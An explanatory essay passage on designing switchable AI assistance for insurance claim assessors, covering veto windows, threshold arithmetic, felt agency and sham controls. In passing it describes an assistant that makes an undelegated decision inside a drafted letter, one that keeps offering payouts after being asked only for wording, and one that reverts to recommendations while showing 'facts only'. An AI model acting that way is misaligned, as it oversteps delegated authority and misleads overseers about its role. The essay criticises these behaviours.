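She will also need to know where the AI left off. Several of Luo and colleagues' participants couldn't follow the reasons for the AI's moves, and one suggested a commentary so that the player could continue from there. When the AI hands back a claim, it could list what it has checked, what it hasn't and why it favoured a particular payout. The participants asked for explanations, but the experiment didn't test whether explanations helped.

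Undoing a change in the level of assistance involves restoring the old level and reversing the decisions made at the new one. Returning the switch to "recommend" prevents further automatic payments but recovers none of the money already sent, so the system also needs a way to find and reverse recent payments. Luo and colleagues gave both groups with AI help a button that stopped the AI in the middle of its moves, so their experiment can't show how much the button contributed to anyone's sense of control.

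Zhu and colleagues propose that an AI's action should take effect after a set period unless the user vetoes it. They didn't test the idea, and they warn that it saves little effort if people feel they must check everything. The third version of the claims system works this way. With 400 automatic payments in an eight-hour day, the assessor has 72 seconds for each. If a proper review takes 10 minutes, she can review only 48 of them, or 12%. Her veto gives her real control over those 48 but little over the rest, so the company should at least hold back the most doubtful payments until she has seen them.

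### Thresholds for a system with three levels

A system that changes its own level of assistance needs to avoid switching rapidly back and forth. Suppose that assessors get 85 out of 100 claims right alone and 90 with recommendations. Each month, the company tests the AI on 100 old claims whose right answers independent reviewers have already agreed on, and lets it pay claims if it scores high enough.

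With a single cut-off of 92, an AI that is right 92% of the time will pass in about 59% of months and fail in 41%. The level of assistance will therefore change purely by luck in almost half of all months (2 × 0.59 × 0.41 ≈ 0.48).

Separate thresholds prevent most of this. Suppose the AI steps in at a score of 95 or more and steps back only at a score below 89. The same AI will score 95 or more in about 18% of months and below 89 in about 10%, so in the long run the level will change in about

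2 × 0.18 × 0.10 / (0.18 + 0.10) ≈ 0.13

of months, or once every eight months. The assessor gets time to learn each version before the next change. The arithmetic is standard, but nobody has tested whether the extra stability helps assessors feel in control.

Even when the score is high, the system should ask the assessor whether she wants the AI to decide and pay claims before it takes over, and carry on as before if she doesn't answer. Her confirmation is needed because she would lose actual control, even if her ratings didn't change. Moving from automatic payment back to recommendations needs no confirmation, because it returns a choice to her and may be urgent if the AI has begun to make mistakes. The system should still notify her, since her workload will rise.

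The company could also give some weight to felt agency. Suppose it decides that one point on the assessor's ten-point scale is worth one correct claim in 100. That is a value judgement, and the weight should arguably be zero if households bear the cost of the extra mistakes. With this weight, automatic payment is worthwhile only if it beats the 90 correct claims of the middle level by more than L. Recommendations are worthwhile only if they beat the 85 correct claims of unaided assessors by more than G, because G is what the assessor would gain without them. The break-even scores are

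automatic payment: 90 + L

recommendations: 85 + G

For recommendations, the monthly test has assessors decide the old claims with the AI's advice in front of them. Adding and subtracting three points to prevent flicker gives these thresholds:

| Change | G = 2, L = 2 | G = 3, L = 1 | G = 1, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start recommending at | 90 | 91 | 89 |
| Stop recommending below | 84 | 85 | 83 |
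| Offer automatic payment at | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Stop automatic payment below | 89 | 88 | 90 |

If G exceeds L, the middle level becomes less attractive. The assessor loses most of her sense of agency once the AI makes recommendations, so they have to improve her decisions more to be worthwhile, and moving on to automatic payment takes away little more. If L exceeds G, the middle level becomes more attractive because it preserves most of her sense of agency, and automatic payment would take much of it away. If the two are equal, agency raises the break-even score by the same amount at both boundaries. A company that hasn't measured either can reasonably set them equal.

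These thresholds assume that ending automatic payment fully reverses the effect of starting it. If the assessor instead loses three points when automatic payment begins and regains only one when it ends, the break-even score is 93 for starting it and 91 for stopping it. The two thresholds should therefore be further apart, even if luck doesn't affect the test scores.

If an assessor instead loses one point of felt agency when automatic payment starts and regains three when it stops, as the joint-action experiment would suggest, the break-even score is 91 for starting and 93 for stopping. A company whose AI scores 92, between the two, should then apparently keep starting and stopping automatic payment, because each round adds two points to the assessor's ratings. But that gain would come only from taking control away and giving it back. If felt agency depends on what came before, the company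 should judge a policy by assessors' average ratings over months, rather than by adding up their reactions to each change.

### Assistants without a visible setting

Zhu and colleagues compare their adviser to an ordinary chat assistant, their coach to the study modes in some chat products, and their delegate to AI agents that act without asking for approval at each step. But a single conversation can move between all three without anyone changing a setting.

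Suppose the assessor has a chat assistant gather evidence by asking it what the policy says about slow leaks. She then asks what it would pay, and it recommends an amount. Finally, she asks for a letter to the household, and the assistant writes one that refuses part of the claim for a reason she hadn't considered. If she signs it without noticing, the AI has made a decision she never delegated to it. At no point could the system have compared a score with a threshold or announced a change in its role.

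The AI's part can also stay large after the assessor wants it to shrink. *When History Overrides Intent* is about how earlier interaction with a language model can override what the user later wants. If the assessor has asked the AI to suggest a payout on ten claims, she may ask only for the wording of a clause on the eleventh and get a suggested payout as well. This is path dependence in the assistant's behaviour, separate from any path dependence in her sense of agency. It would also spoil a switching study, because the AI's part wouldn't actually have shrunk.

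Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built *HumanAgencyBench* to test whether AI assistants support users' agency, for example by asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. Using simulated requests, they found low to moderate support, with large differences between developers and between the behaviors tested. The assistants they tested are now more than a year old, and they scored the assistants' answers rather than how much control real users felt.

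It is sensible for the assistant to base its level of involvement on the user's latest request, not her habits. If she asks what the policy says, it should answer and perhaps ask whether she wants a recommendation before giving one. If she asks for a letter, it should point out any decision in the draft that she hasn't made, for example by writing, "This letter refuses the cost of the new floor. Do you want that?" In the office game, when a player gave a command that seemed mistaken, the more autonomous robots could suggest an alternative, but they followed the original command unless the player accepted the alternative. An assistant could likewise follow the user's original instruction when she rejects its advice.

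Asking the operator about every small choice would be tiring. The assistant should ask when the answer would change what happens to somebody, such as whether a household gets its money, and decide minor details itself, such as the layout of a letter. No known experiment has tested how these rules affect the sense of agency.

A visible setting might still help. The assessor could choose "facts only" for an afternoon, and the assistant could keep to it until she changed it. The company would then know when the AI's level had changed, which it must know to measure G and L. It would also have to check the assistant's answers against the setting, because a model can go back to giving recommendations while the screen still shows "facts only".

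### Controls that change nothing

A serious objection to designing for felt agency is that a control with no effect may raise ratings, just as silent corrections can. The company could add a slider marked "AI influence" that changes only the colour of the recommendation box, or ask assessors to confirm payments it has already sent. Assessors may not notice, because someone who moves a slider and then sees a recommendation she likes has little evidence that the slider did nothing.

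The company should measure how much control assessors actually have as well as how much they feel they have, and it should test each feature separately. To test the slider, it can run the same 100 test claims at the lowest and highest settings and count how many of the AI's recommendations differ. If none do, the slider has no practical effect. To test the veto, it can have assessors veto a random sample of pending test payments and count how many are stopped in time. To test a return to the evidence-gathering level, it can give the same claims to two assessors who disagree, before and after the change. If the AI really has a smaller part in the decision, the outcome should depend more on which assessor handles the claim.

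A slider that changes 30 recommendations can pass such a check even if it makes them worse, so the company also has to check the quality of the decisions. It should reject any control that raises an assessor's ratings without doing what its label says, because she will rely on that control when she signs for a payment.
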